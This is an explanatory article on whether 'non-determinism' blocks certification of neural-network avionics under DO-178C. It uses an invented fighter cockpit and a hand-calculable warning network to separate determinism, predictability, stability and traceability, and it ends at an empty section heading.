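# What "non-deterministic" means when neural-network avionics are certified

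## Neural networks in the cockpit and how airborne software is approved

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems, such as navigation, flight control, communication and displays. Most of them run on software, and an aircraft may enter service only after an authority has accepted evidence that this software is safe. The best-known civil aviation authorities are the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Manufacturers and research agencies have test-flown avionics that contain neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. NASA flew one in an F-15 to compensate for damage to the aircraft, and Airbus built one to recognise the runway for automatic take-offs of an A350.

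A common objection to certifying neural networks is that they are "non-deterministic". In the early 1990s, according to Schweiger, Annighoefer and colleagues in *Classification for Avionics Capabilities Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, researchers already thought that "deterministic" rule-based systems could meet the software guidance of the day but expected learning systems to stay out of civil aircraft. Strictly, a deterministic system gives identical outputs for identical inputs. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, notes that people also use the word loosely for conventional software as opposed to machine learning, although a network with fixed weights may be deterministic too if the hardware is suitable. The objection therefore covers several separate worries: people cannot read how a network arrives at its output, rounding differs between processors, computing time varies,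 language models may pick words at random, and nobody knows what a network will do with an untested input.

### Neural networks, training and inference

A neural network is a long calculation that proceeds in layers. Its input is a list of numbers; for a camera image, these are the brightness values of the pixels. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a number of its own, the weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. For a unit with two inputs the formula is

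y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, w₁ and w₂ the weights and b the constant. A common choice for f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums alone. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 0.8 and −1.0 and a constant of 0.1, the unit's output is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer gives the answer, such as the position of an aircraft in the picture and a score for how likely it is to be one.

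A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights and needs a million multiplications. The program that carries them out can still be short because it repeats the same multiply-and-add step. Networks of the same shape differ in the values of their weights, which no engineer picks by hand.

Training is the procedure that sets them. Bello, Geißler and colleagues (2024), in *Towards certifiable AI in aviation*, describe the usual loop. Engineers collect examples and split them into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The training program runs a batch of training examples through the network and computes the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then calculates, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would change the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

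new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in weight)

One pass through the whole training set is an epoch, and training usually takes many. After each epoch the engineers check the loss on the validation set, because a network can memorise its training examples and still do badly on others. They keep the test set for a final check.

They may then shrink the network to fit an aircraft computer, for instance by deleting weights that matter little or by storing each weight with fewer bits. Then they freeze it. Bello and colleagues point out that any later change reopens the whole qualification process.

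Inference means running the finished network on an input to get its output, without computing a loss or changing any weights. A frozen network is trained on the ground before release and runs only inference in flight. According to The Air Current, the first certification efforts focus on frozen networks.

A large language model is a neural network trained on a vast amount of text. It works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a reply one token at a time. The software converts the text so far into numbers, and the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has tens of thousands of tokens or more. A selection rule picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the chosen token marks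 the end of the reply. A reply of 100 tokens takes about 100 rounds of inference. Suppose the text so far is "Wingman two, turn" and the network gives "left" a probability of 0.60 and "right" 0.35. Picking "right" instead of "left" reverses the instruction, and every later token depends on that choice.

### Failure conditions and probability targets

Approval begins with the aircraft and its functions, well before anyone examines code. Engineers list what each function does and work out how its failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, stresses that failure includes malfunction and unintended function as well as loss of function, and that loss is often the least serious of these. For example, an altimeter that shows a plausible but wrong altitude can be worse than one that goes blank.

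A failure condition is the effect of a failure on the aircraft and crew. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large civil aeroplanes, defines five grades of failure condition and gives the allowable average probability per flight hour for each. The grade also determines the design assurance level, from A to E, of the software that performs the affected function.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | Level |
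|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra workload | About 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra workload | About 10⁻³ or less | D |
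| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No target | E |

The figure of 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from aircraft systems. That allowed a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Regulators later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided this limit equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. Rushby derives the figure another way. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulates about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has a hundred such failure conditions and none of them is to occur in the life of the fleet, the allowed rate for each is again about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

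A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no test program can demonstrate such a rate by waiting for failures. For hardware, engineers calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of the parts and the number of parts that would have to fail together. The FAA does not accept the calculation alone. A single failure must not cause a catastrophe, however improbable, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur.

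This arithmetic does not work for software, which does not wear out and fails because of mistakes in its requirements, design or code. *Introduction to DO-178C*, by the software test tool supplier Rapita Systems, notes that the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for such mistakes. A complex system also has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance instead, which is a disciplined process for finding and removing errors. The more severe the failure condition, the more rigorous the process must be.

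### The evidence under DO-178C

For software, that process is DO-178C, which is published in Europe as ED-12C. The first version dates from 1982 and the current one from December 2011. EASA's *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the agency's guidance on airborne software, recognises DO-178C as an acceptable means of showing compliance but does not require it. An applicant may use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of safety and EASA approves it.

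DO-178C sets objectives and describes activities that can satisfy them and the evidence that they have been met. Rapita Systems counts 71 objectives at level A, 69 at level B and 62 at level C. Level E has none. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the ten tables that contain the objectives. Five of the tables concern verification, and the others cover planning, development, configuration management, quality assurance and contact with the authority.

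The evidence forms a chain from system requirements to tests. For example, a system requirement might be that the pilot receives a warning when fuel falls below 500 kilograms, except during refuelling. Software engineers refine it into high-level requirements and, at levels C and above, into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. Reviewers check each step against the one before. Traceability records link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A tester derives the expected results from the requirement, sets the fuel to 501, 500 and 499 kilograms, and compares the program's behaviour with those results. Other tests use abnormal values, such as a negative quantity of fuel.

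*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. At level D, the argument rests on two premises: the high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of the system requirements, and the executable code satisfies the high-level requirements. Both are necessary, since a program can meet its high-level requirements and still fail to do its job if those requirements are wrong. Holloway and Graydon also found that the guidance often gives no reason why a particular set of objectives should be sufficient.

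Structural coverage measures how much of the code the requirements-based tests have exercised, and it becomes stricter with the level. According to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, level D calls for a test of every requirement but no measurement of the code. At level C the tests must also run every statement. At level B every decision must come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, under which the tests must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "warn if fuel is low and the aircraft is not refuelling", three tests are enough:

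- fuel low, not refuelling: warning
- fuel sufficient, not refuelling: no warning
- fuel low, refuelling: no warning

The first and second tests differ only in the fuel, and the first and third differ only in the refuelling. Rushby identifies three purposes behind the MC/DC objective. It makes testing thorough, and it exposes code that no requirement accounts for. It also forces the requirements to be about as detailed as the code, because the tests have to come from the requirements.

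All this evidence concerns correctness, while the targets in the table are rates of failure. Rushby calls this a conundrum: why should more evidence of correctness justify a lower rate? The answer Rushby favours starts from the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software contributes nothing to the failure rate, so

failure rate = probability of imperfection × failure rate if imperfect

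If an assessor puts the chance of a dangerous flaw at one in a thousand, and flawed software would fail once in a million hours, the expected failure rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. More assurance lowers the estimated chance of a flaw, but that estimate is a judgement, and nobody can measure the chance directly.

Software is perfect in this sense if it meets the requirements that the engineers should have written. Rushby reported in 2011 that investigators had not attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software followed unsafe requirements and repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor.

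These civil rules do not cover combat aircraft, which each nation certifies under its own airworthiness code. DO-178C still applies to them because military authorities and buyers adopt it. Capdevila Llompart (2023), in *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, lists the Joint Strike Fighter among the aircraft that must comply. According to the tool supplier LDRA, military programmes apply the standard through supplier contracts, alongside military documents such as the US handbook MIL-HDBK-516C. Military authorities may accept more risk for the sake of the mission, and Capdevila Llompart gives a safety objective of 10⁻⁶ per flight hour for the whole aircraft.

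### An example cockpit

The following single-seat fighter is an invented illustration. Its cockpit has three functions, each with a frozen neural network at its core:

- **Function A** detects other aircraft in camera images and marks them on the pilot's display.
- **Function B** takes the detected aircraft and the data from other sensors, ranks the threats and recommends a response, such as a turn away from a missile.
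- **Function C** is a language model that answers the pilot's questions and drafts orders to uncrewed wingmen, the drones that fly with the fighter. The pilot approves each order before it goes out.

Schweiger and colleagues list civil or military counterparts to most of this: cameras that detect other aircraft without transponders, threat prediction, a virtual co-pilot, spoken commands and Boeing's uncrewed "loyal wingman".

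Engineers can assess the hazards without knowing what is inside the networks. The FAA makes a similar point about windshear warning systems, whose software may be complex but whose failures amount to false alerts, misleading information and loss of the warning. Function A can likewise stop working, mark an aircraft that is not there, or miss one that is. If the pilot also has radar and uses the camera as an extra aid, a missed aircraft might be a major failure condition, which means level C. If an autopilot relies on the camera alone to avoid collisions, the same miss could be catastrophic, even with identical network weights. The software would then need level A, and the design would still be unacceptable if a single failure of Function A could cause a collision.

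Functions B and C leave the decision to the pilot, which lowers the grade only if the pilot can be expected to catch a mistake. The FAA gives credit for crew action when the applicant has verified that the crew will recognise the problem and have a reasonable chance of dealing with it in time. It does not consider numerical estimates of crew error feasible, so the applicant relies on the judgement of pilots and human-factors specialists and, where necessary, on simulator trials. A fluent order that sends the wrong drone to the right place is much harder to catch than a blank screen, particularly for a pilot who has two seconds to read it.

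## What determinism means and where DO-178C asks for it

The usual case against approving functions like these has three steps:

1. DO-178C accepts only deterministic software.
2. Neural networks are non-deterministic.
3. Therefore no authority can approve a neural network under DO-178C.

Few authors set out the whole argument. *Artificial Intelligence and avionics software per DO-178C*, a 2021 post by the avionics consultancy AFuzion, comes closest. It describes a paradox in which AI seems to be non-deterministic but safety-critical standards require determinism. The post rejects the conclusion that AI can't be used in safety-critical systems and predicts that it will be within about ten years, with conventional programs checking its decisions.

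More often, an author asserts that networks are non-deterministic without further explanation. EUROCAE, the organisation behind ED-12C, has a working group that prepares certification standards for AI. The group's page, *WG-114*, lists among the group's aims a common-sense approach to certifying AI, which "unlike other avionics software, has fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), a paper on self-flying aircraft, attributes the difficulty of verifying neural networks to their "nonlinear and non-deterministic nature". *Certification Considerations for Flight Critical Complex Non-traditionally Developed Software* (2022) raises the question of whether such software can be certified at all, given its "non-deterministic aspects". Zietsman (2026) goes furthest, concluding in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that aviation's requirements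 break down for AI systems because those systems are non-deterministic.

These sources use the word in different senses. AFuzion defines true AI as software that learns, so that identical inputs later yield a different output. By that definition a frozen network is not AI, and the paradox does not affect it. An industry source in Military Embedded Systems' *AI in safety-certification efforts evolving* says that AI does not currently produce deterministic code, by which the source means that standard safety methods cannot analyse what goes on inside the "AI engine". That objection is about analysis, and it would apply equally to a program that always gives the same output for the same input. Zietsman gives several reasons in one paragraph: nobody can trace a network's behaviour to its requirements, the link between requirements and implementation is statistical, and language models that sample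 may answer the same question differently. Of these, only sampling makes outputs differ for identical inputs.

The argument is valid only if "deterministic" has the same meaning throughout. If it means that identical inputs give identical outputs, the claim that neural networks are non-deterministic is false for a frozen network on suitable hardware, which does the same multiplications with the same weights every time. If it means "written by people from requirements they can trace to the code", networks do lack that property, and DO-178C does demand something like it at the higher levels. But the argument is then no longer about randomness, and removing every random step would bring a network no closer to approval.

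Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues at Xwing, a company that develops autonomous flight, reach a similar conclusion in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023), though their argument does not mention randomness. They hold that processes such as DO-178 cannot be applied to neural networks because the trained parameters matter at least as much as the code that processes them, and nobody can understand those parameters directly.

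The conclusion is also too sweeping. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) reviews the DO-178C objectives for level D, which covers failures with minor effects, and finds that a machine-learning component can satisfy them despite major incompatibilities between machine learning and traditional development. FAA Order 8110.49 (2003) describes the main purpose of the level D objectives as thoroughly investigating how the software behaves and controlling its configuration. Engineers can investigate a network's behaviour without reading its weights. At level C and above, they also need low-level requirements and code coverage, and networks fit those demands much less well.

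The argument made better sense for networks that kept learning in flight. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, Jacklin (2008) reported that flight controllers with learning algorithms had not reached commercial use after decades of research, and blamed the certification process. NASA and Honeywell later studied such systems for the FAA. The study's objectives contrasted "adaptive" with "deterministic" systems, but in its report, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) found the terms so complex that they stopped using them after the terminology chapter. They wrote that an adaptive system's output may be deterministic or not, depending on where and how the system uses feedback. They asked instead whether engineers can understand, predict and verify the effects of the adaptation.

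### Determinism, predictability and stability

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper that previews the agency's requirements for machine learning, defines separately several properties that the argument runs together:

- Determinism has the strict sense already given: identical inputs, identical outputs.
- Predictability is the degree to which someone can make a correct quantitative forecast of the system's state. Missing information or excessive complexity can limit it.
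- Stability of the model means that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output.
- Stability of the learning algorithm means that small changes in the training data do not greatly change the model that training produces.

Determinism is a yes-or-no property, while predictability comes in degrees and depends partly on what the forecaster knows. For the stability of a model, EASA gives a formula:

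‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε

Here x and x′ are two inputs, f is the model and the double bars measure distance. If the inputs are less than δ apart, the outputs must be less than ε apart. For Function A, the aircraft detector, engineers might require that a change of less than 1% in the brightness of every pixel moves an aircraft's marked position by less than two pixels. The formula does not set δ or ε, so "stable" means little until someone states both.

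The stability of the learning algorithm concerns what happens before release. Training programs usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. EASA mentions this "stochastic origin" as one reason people struggle to understand what such applications do. This randomness ends when engineers choose one network and freeze it.

In *Determinism and Autonomy in the National Airspace System (NAS)*, a paper on unmanned aircraft, Neidhoefer, Gibson and colleagues (2007) distinguish two kinds of determinism. They call a system ideally deterministic if exactly repeated inputs and starting conditions give exactly repeated outputs, and functionally deterministic if the outputs repeat whenever an observer can measure no difference in the inputs and starting conditions.

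Their example is a drone that turns right if an obstacle lies at a relative heading of zero degrees or more, and left otherwise. It meets one obstacle at +0.01° and turns right, then meets another at −0.01° and turns left. To an observer who can measure headings only to within 1°, the two situations look the same. The program is ideally deterministic, but this observer cannot predict which way the drone will turn.

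Neidhoefer and colleagues value determinism because it helps aircraft coordinate. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude and each turns left or right at random. Half the time they turn towards the same side and remain on a collision course. If each pilot knows that the other will turn right, as the rules of the air require, both turn right and pass safely. The researchers also expect deterministic behaviour to make certification easier and other airspace users more comfortable.

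They illustrated the point with simulations of five vehicles, four of which had to reach goals on the far side of a shared collision point. The vehicles used potential fields, a method in which the goal attracts a vehicle and obstacles repel it. Across four runs, the researchers randomly changed the starting positions by amounts too small for a pilot or controller to notice, and the vehicles took drastically different paths. With another guidance method, the paths stayed much the same even with considerable noise in the starting positions. The team then flew a real drone past a simulated hovering aircraft and showed that they could choose the drone's avoidance route by changing the settings. Four runs of one scenario show that the methods differ, but they do not measure how often the difference would matter in traffic.

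Neidhoefer and colleagues add that determinism may be undesirable in a war zone, which matters for a fighter. An opponent who has learned that Function B always recommends the same turn can aim for where the aircraft will be. But the pilot and wingmen need to know what to expect.

The drone example also shows that instability is not unique to neural networks. Any function that chooses between two actions has a boundary where a tiny change in the input flips the output. The fuel warning in the previous section switches on between 500 and 499 kilograms. Engineers accept this because the requirement defines the boundary, so they can test both sides of it. A network that sorts images into "aircraft" and "no aircraft" also has boundaries, but nobody has written down where they are.

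### What counts as an input

"Identical inputs" sounds clear until someone has to list the inputs. Suppose the fuel warning comes on only after five seconds of low readings, so that sloshing fuel does not set it off. A reading of 499 kilograms then gives no warning at one moment and a warning a few seconds later. The program is still deterministic, because it stores how long the fuel has been low, and this stored value helps to determine the output. The full description is

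(output, new state) = F(input, old state)

where the state is everything the program remembers. The definition of a deterministic system given by Wilkinson and colleagues allows for this: the same input leads to a predictable future state if one knows the initial state and the sequence of states in between.

A network that learns in flight stores its changing weights as part of its state. AFuzion's example of non-determinism is a program that answers the same question differently after learning, but that program is deterministic once the weights count as an input. It is still not easy to approve, because its state in service differs from the state that was tested, which is a separate problem from randomness. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that engineers can predict an adaptive system's performance only if they know its learning history, and that history does not exist until the aircraft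 flies.

Other inputs are easier to overlook:

- A random seed is the number from which a program computes its "random" numbers. The same seed gives the same sequence.
- A clock reading can enter a calculation directly, for example when a program estimates how far a target has moved since the last image.
- Other jobs on the processor can delay a program or change the order in which its parts run.

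The definition is useful only if engineers can record and restore the inputs it lists. Otherwise, someone could call any system deterministic by adding more inputs, down to the voltage in each circuit. For Function C, the language model, the list would include the conversation so far, the weights, the temperature, the seed, the software versions and the processor type. If an engineer restores all of these and the answer still changes, something outside the list is affecting it.

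### Four test cases

Simple programs show how far the definitions come apart.

A seeded random-number generator computes each number from the one before. A small one might multiply the current number by 5, add 3 and keep the remainder after division by 16. From a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on, in the same order every time. Practical generators use much larger numbers. With the better ones, someone who sees only the outputs can't find a usable pattern, but anyone who has the seed can compute the whole sequence in advance. A test that depends on such a generator is repeatable if the tester fixes the seed.

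A chaotic equation involves no random numbers at all. Take the rule

next x = 4x(1 − x)

and start at 0.2. The next values are 0.64, 0.9216 and 0.289. Starting at 0.2001 instead gives nearly the same numbers at first, but after 13 steps the two sequences stand at about 0.0002 and 0.74. The rule is fully deterministic, and a person can read it in a second. Yet someone who knows the starting value to only three decimal places cannot forecast the thirteenth step. Short code and exact repetition are therefore no guarantee of predictability.

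A race condition is an error in which the result depends on the relative timing of two tasks. Suppose two tasks each add one to a count of missile warnings, which stands at 5. Each task reads the count, adds one and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the count becomes 7. If both read the 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one warning is lost, even though the input data are the same. Wilkinson and colleagues use such multithreaded programs, in which several tasks share memory, to show that non-determinism also occurs in conventional software. Nobody concludes from this that DO-178C excludes conventional software. Wilkinson and colleagues instead propose designing the program so that the order of events does not affect the result that matters.

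Finally, a lookup table could have an entry for every possible 32-bit number, about 4.3 billion in all, with each entry set to "warn" or "do not warn" by a coin toss. The table would be deterministic, and a reviewer could read any entry. But we would learn nothing about the remaining entries from a million successful tests, because each was set independently. The only adequate test would be to check every entry, which would take 50 days at a thousand tests per second. The FAA's list of the contents of DO-178C does include exhaustive input testing among the alternative methods. With two 32-bit inputs, however, the table would have 1.8 × 10¹⁹ entries, and checking them all would take 585 years even at a billion tests per second.

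| Example | Do identical inputs give identical outputs? | Who can forecast the output? | Do small input changes have small effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded generator | Yes, if the seed counts as an input | Anyone who knows the rule and the seed | No |
| Chaotic equation | Yes | Anyone, but only a few steps ahead unless the start is known exactly | Only for a few steps |
| Race condition | Only if the order of events counts as an input | Hardly anyone | The output can change with no change in the data |
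| Arbitrary lookup table | Yes | Anyone who has the table, one entry at a time | No |

The lookup table is the most instructive of these for neural networks. It is deterministic, but ordinary testing is inadequate for it because testers normally assume that a program that works at 300 and 499 kilograms also works at 400. That assumption is reasonable for conventional code, where a reviewer can see that the same instructions handle all three values. Unlike the arbitrary table, a network usually treats similar inputs alike, but this needs to be supported by separate evidence.

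### The demands of DO-178C

No DO-178C objective mentions determinism. *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a NASA contractor report (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), describes the idea behind current certification as the need to completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates. Determinism helps with verification, because a result obtained on the ground then holds in the air under the same conditions, but it doesn't help with specification. Some of the demands that follow from this idea depend on determinism much more than others.

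Determinism matters most for repeatable tests. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, one passing run is enough for each test case. If it fails at random in 1% of runs, a single run will miss the problem 99% of the time, and even 100 runs have a 37% chance of showing no failure. The tester would need about 300 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate for that test case is below 1%. Random behaviour therefore turns each test into a statistical experiment, which is feasible but requires many runs.

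The tests must also apply to the software that will fly. *Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* finds that the requirements-based testing methods in DO-178B and DO-178C rest on the unstated assumption that the software is not adaptive. A frozen network satisfies this assumption, unlike one that learns in flight. For adaptive systems, the report describes the main task as writing correct and complete high-level requirements, along with constraints on what the whole system may do.

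Whether a requirement is verifiable is a separate question from whether the program is deterministic. According to Zietsman, DO-178C expects a requirement to be accurate, unambiguous, consistent, verifiable, traceable and suitably detailed, and not to introduce unintended functions. "Function A shall recognise aircraft" fails this standard, even for a conventional program, because it does not specify which aircraft, how far away or in what weather. A requirement can also be verifiable when the program contains a random element. Suppose a radio must wait a random time between 10 and 50 milliseconds before it repeats a lost message, so that two radios do not keep interrupting each other. No test can predict the exact delay, but a test can check that it stays within the limits.

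The demand for no unintended function means the software must not do things nobody asked for. Zietsman explains that under DO-178C, code without a corresponding requirement is a defect in the evidence even if it works correctly. A deterministic program can violate this demand every time it runs. The demand is especially difficult for a neural network, because training may produce responses that no engineer intended and that can't be seen in the code. EASA uses the related term "unintended behaviour" for unexpected operation contrary to the intended function.

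Bounded timing means that the program must finish before its deadline. Avionics programs often work in frames, short periods of fixed length in which they read the sensors, compute and send out results. DO-178C includes worst-case execution time among the points to check when engineers review source code, but it does not require a program to take the same time in every frame. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the exact processor cycle in which a calculation takes place may vary dramatically from one frame to the next. The calculation only has to be complete before the frame ends.

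### The rule about deterministic tools

DO-178B, the older version of the standard, explicitly requires determinism, but the requirement applies to tools used on the ground, such as code generators and test programs. Under section 12.2, only deterministic tools could be qualified, meaning tools that produce the same output for the same input data in the same environment. Qualification lets engineers rely on a tool without checking its output, so a tool whose output they verify anyway does not need it.

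This passage is a rule about tools, not airborne software, so it does not support the claim that DO-178 accepts only deterministic programs. It caused trouble even as a rule about tools. In *N 8110.91* (2001), a notice on tool qualification, the FAA observed that applicants often misinterpreted the criteria of section 12.2 and applied them inconsistently.

DO-178C keeps a short section on when a tool needs qualification and at what level. The detailed guidance moved to a companion document, DO-330, under which a tool's qualification is valid only for the conditions in which it was obtained. According to Zietsman's summary, an applicant can reuse a qualified tool without further work if the tool, its requirements, its records and its operating environment all stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool changes, the applicant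 must requalify it to an extent that depends on what the change affects. Because reuse depends on whether earlier evidence still applies, a tool that gives identical outputs on every run can still lose its qualification after an update.

For neural networks, the tool in question would be the training program. It may produce a different network on each run because its starting weights are random, but engineers who verify the finished network do not have to rely on the training program being right. The difficulty is then in verifying the network well enough, and making the training run repeatable would not remove it.

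### Software levels and failure rates

Another version of the objection is that a neural network is merely probable, whereas conventional software is certain. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), for example, contrasts "deterministic code", which engineers can validate against strict requirements, with the "statistical inference models" of modern neural networks. This suggests that deterministic code has no failure rate, or that DO-178C guarantees a very low one.

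DO-178C states that developing software to a given level does not assign it a failure rate, and that a safety assessment cannot use the level as it uses the measured failure rate of a hardware part. Nobody has shown by measurement that level A software meets the 10⁻⁹ target for the functions it serves. DO-178C's table of contents lists software reliability models only under alternative methods.

Deterministic software can still have a failure rate. Rushby explains in *Aircraft Software Certification* that a programming error is certain to cause a failure whenever the right circumstances arise. Those circumstances, however, arise at random. Suppose a deterministic image-processing program gives a wrong answer for one image in a million and receives 20 new, unrelated images per second. It will make a mistake about every 14 hours on average, although replaying the same image would reproduce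 the mistake exactly.

The same reasoning applies to a frozen network. When its developers report that it detects 99% of aircraft, the percentage depends on the mix of images in their test set, and the network still gives the same result every time it processes the same image. An authority can reasonably ask how well the test set represents the conditions the network will meet in flight. But it cannot reject the network for lacking a failure rate under DO-178C, because conventional software does not have one either. An applicant also cannot replace the DO-178C objectives with a good test score, because such a score satisfies none of them.

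### The separate worries

With learning in flight set aside, because all three functions in the example cockpit are frozen, five distinct worries remain. They bear on the demands of DO-178C in different ways:

- Unreadable weights threaten the demand for traceability and make unintended functions hard to find.
- Rounding differences threaten the repeatability of tests, because a result from the laboratory may not exactly match the result in the aircraft.
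- Variable execution time threatens the demand for bounded timing, because a correct answer may arrive after its deadline.
- Random sampling in a language model is non-determinism by design, and it threatens both repeatable tests and clear expected results.
- Unknown behaviour on untested inputs threatens the step from a limited number of passed tests to confidence in everything else the aircraft will meet.

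## Frozen networks that repeat exactly but cannot be read

A frozen network that runs as fixed sequential code is an ordinary deterministic program. The following invented one is small enough to calculate by hand. Its input is the distance x to another aircraft in kilometres, and it should warn the pilot when that distance is below 5 km. It has two units, Far and Near, and an output score:

Far = max(0, 5 − x)

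Near = max(0, 2 − x)

score = Far − 3 × Near

The program warns the pilot if the score is above zero. At 4 km, Far is 1, Near is 0 and the score is 1, so the warning comes on. This happens in every run because the program uses no random numbers, clock or stored data from earlier inputs, and it always does the sums in the same order.

A detector with millions of weights is the same kind of program with more arithmetic. In *Certifiable and efficient implementation of machine learning algorithms on avionics systems*, De Albuquerque Silva, Pagetti and colleagues (2023) implement networks trained before release under a subset of the DO-178C demands. They describe the trained network formally and require the avionics code to preserve the meaning of that description, so an engineer can trace every number in the code back to the network. But at level C and above, DO-178C also demands that each part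 of the design be traceable to a requirement. A number set by training, as the 3 in the example would be, is not.

The worry about frozen networks is that people cannot tell from the weights what a network will do or why. This opacity has nothing to do with randomness, and it affects some DO-178C objectives much more than others.

### High-level and low-level requirements

Engineers can write high-level requirements for a network, though "detect an aircraft" is too vague to be one. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel wrote a set for a hypothetical detector of airport signs. The network receives a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels. It must find more than 95% of the signs that are between 10 and 30 pixels high, give their type and position, and finish within 100 milliseconds.

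The 95% requirement is testable, but it doesn't specify which failures are allowed. If Function A, the aircraft detector, had to find 95% of aircraft, it could miss every aircraft approaching head-on and still pass if fewer than 5% of the test images showed one. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, accept that such a function can't be expected to pass all its tests. They propose a "domain coverage model", which divides the operating conditions into parts and links each image in the dataset to one of them. For Function A, the parts might include head-on, crossing and overtaking aircraft, each against sky, cloud and ground. Engineers could then set a separate target for each part, so a failure on all head-on aircraft would be visible even if the overall average was high.

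Low-level requirements, which must be detailed enough to code from, are a harder problem. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if engineers could break a task such as recognising pedestrians into steps that precise, they could program the steps by hand. Engineers use networks for tasks where this has failed. If they are right, the difficulty comes from the task, so a more readable type of network would not remove it.

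An engineer can still write a precise requirement such as "the weight from Near to the score shall be −3". *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* takes this route and treats the whole trained network as a low-level requirement. The precedent is model-based development, in which engineers draw a diagram of, say, a flight controller and generate code from it. A reviewer can compare that diagram with the high-level requirements and judge whether it is accurate and consistent. Reviewers can't do this by reading a trained network, so the researchers propose running it on test data instead.

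### Traceability, coverage and unintended functions

In conventional code, a trace is often just a requirement number in a comment above a function. Aravantinos and Diehl explain that it is still useful because an engineer who cannot find a requirement for a piece of code may discover that the code is unnecessary or does something unwanted. A requirement with no code usually means someone forgot to implement it.

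In the small warning network, the 5 matches the requirement to warn below 5 km. The 2 and the −3 match nothing. Are they harmless? Structural coverage is supposed to help with this question, so suppose a tester measures it:

- At 4 km the sum for Near is negative and the program sets it to zero, while Far stays positive. The warning comes on, as it should. This one test runs every statement, which is the coverage that level C demands.
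- At 8 km the score is 0 and there is no warning, which is also correct. Every decision in the program has now come out both true and false. Each decision has only one condition, so the two tests also achieve MC/DC, the measure for level A.
- At 1 km, Far is 4, Near is 1 and the score is 1, so the warning comes on. Both units have now been on in some tests and off in others, in every combination that can occur.

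The network has passed every test, and the tests together achieved full coverage. At 0.3 km, however, Far is 4.7, Near is 1.7 and the score is 4.7 − 5.1 = −0.4, so the warning stays off. It also stays off at every other distance up to half a kilometre, the range where the pilot needs it most.

If a programmer had written this exception, it would have a separate line, such as "if the distance is 0.5 km or less, do not warn". The three tests would not have run that line, the coverage tool would have flagged it, and a reviewer would have asked which requirement it served. In the network, the exception has no line of its own because it results from the combination of 5, 2 and −3. A careful tester would probably still find the fault by trying a distance of zero, but a camera image with thousands of pixels has no such obvious extreme to try.

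Real networks behave the same way under code coverage. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems* cites an experiment in which a single random input ran all of a network's code. Meeting the coverage objective is easy but gives very little information.

Researchers have instead proposed coverage measures for the units, such as whether the tests have switched each unit on or pushed it to the limits of its usual range. The third test above shows the weakness of the simplest measures, since every unit had been on and off and the fault remained. *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Usman and colleagues, who developed coverage measures for networks and found them insensitive to the variety of functions a network performs. Dmitriev and his co-authors list unit coverage as a candidate for the higher levels, but think researchers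 must first study how dependable it is and how much would suit each level.

The silence below half a kilometre is an unintended function, and it is completely repeatable. Repeatability helps an engineer reproduce the fault once somebody has found it, but it does not help anyone find it. For small networks, formal verification (a mathematical proof about all inputs in a range) can find such faults without anyone interpreting the weights.

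### Weights as configuration data

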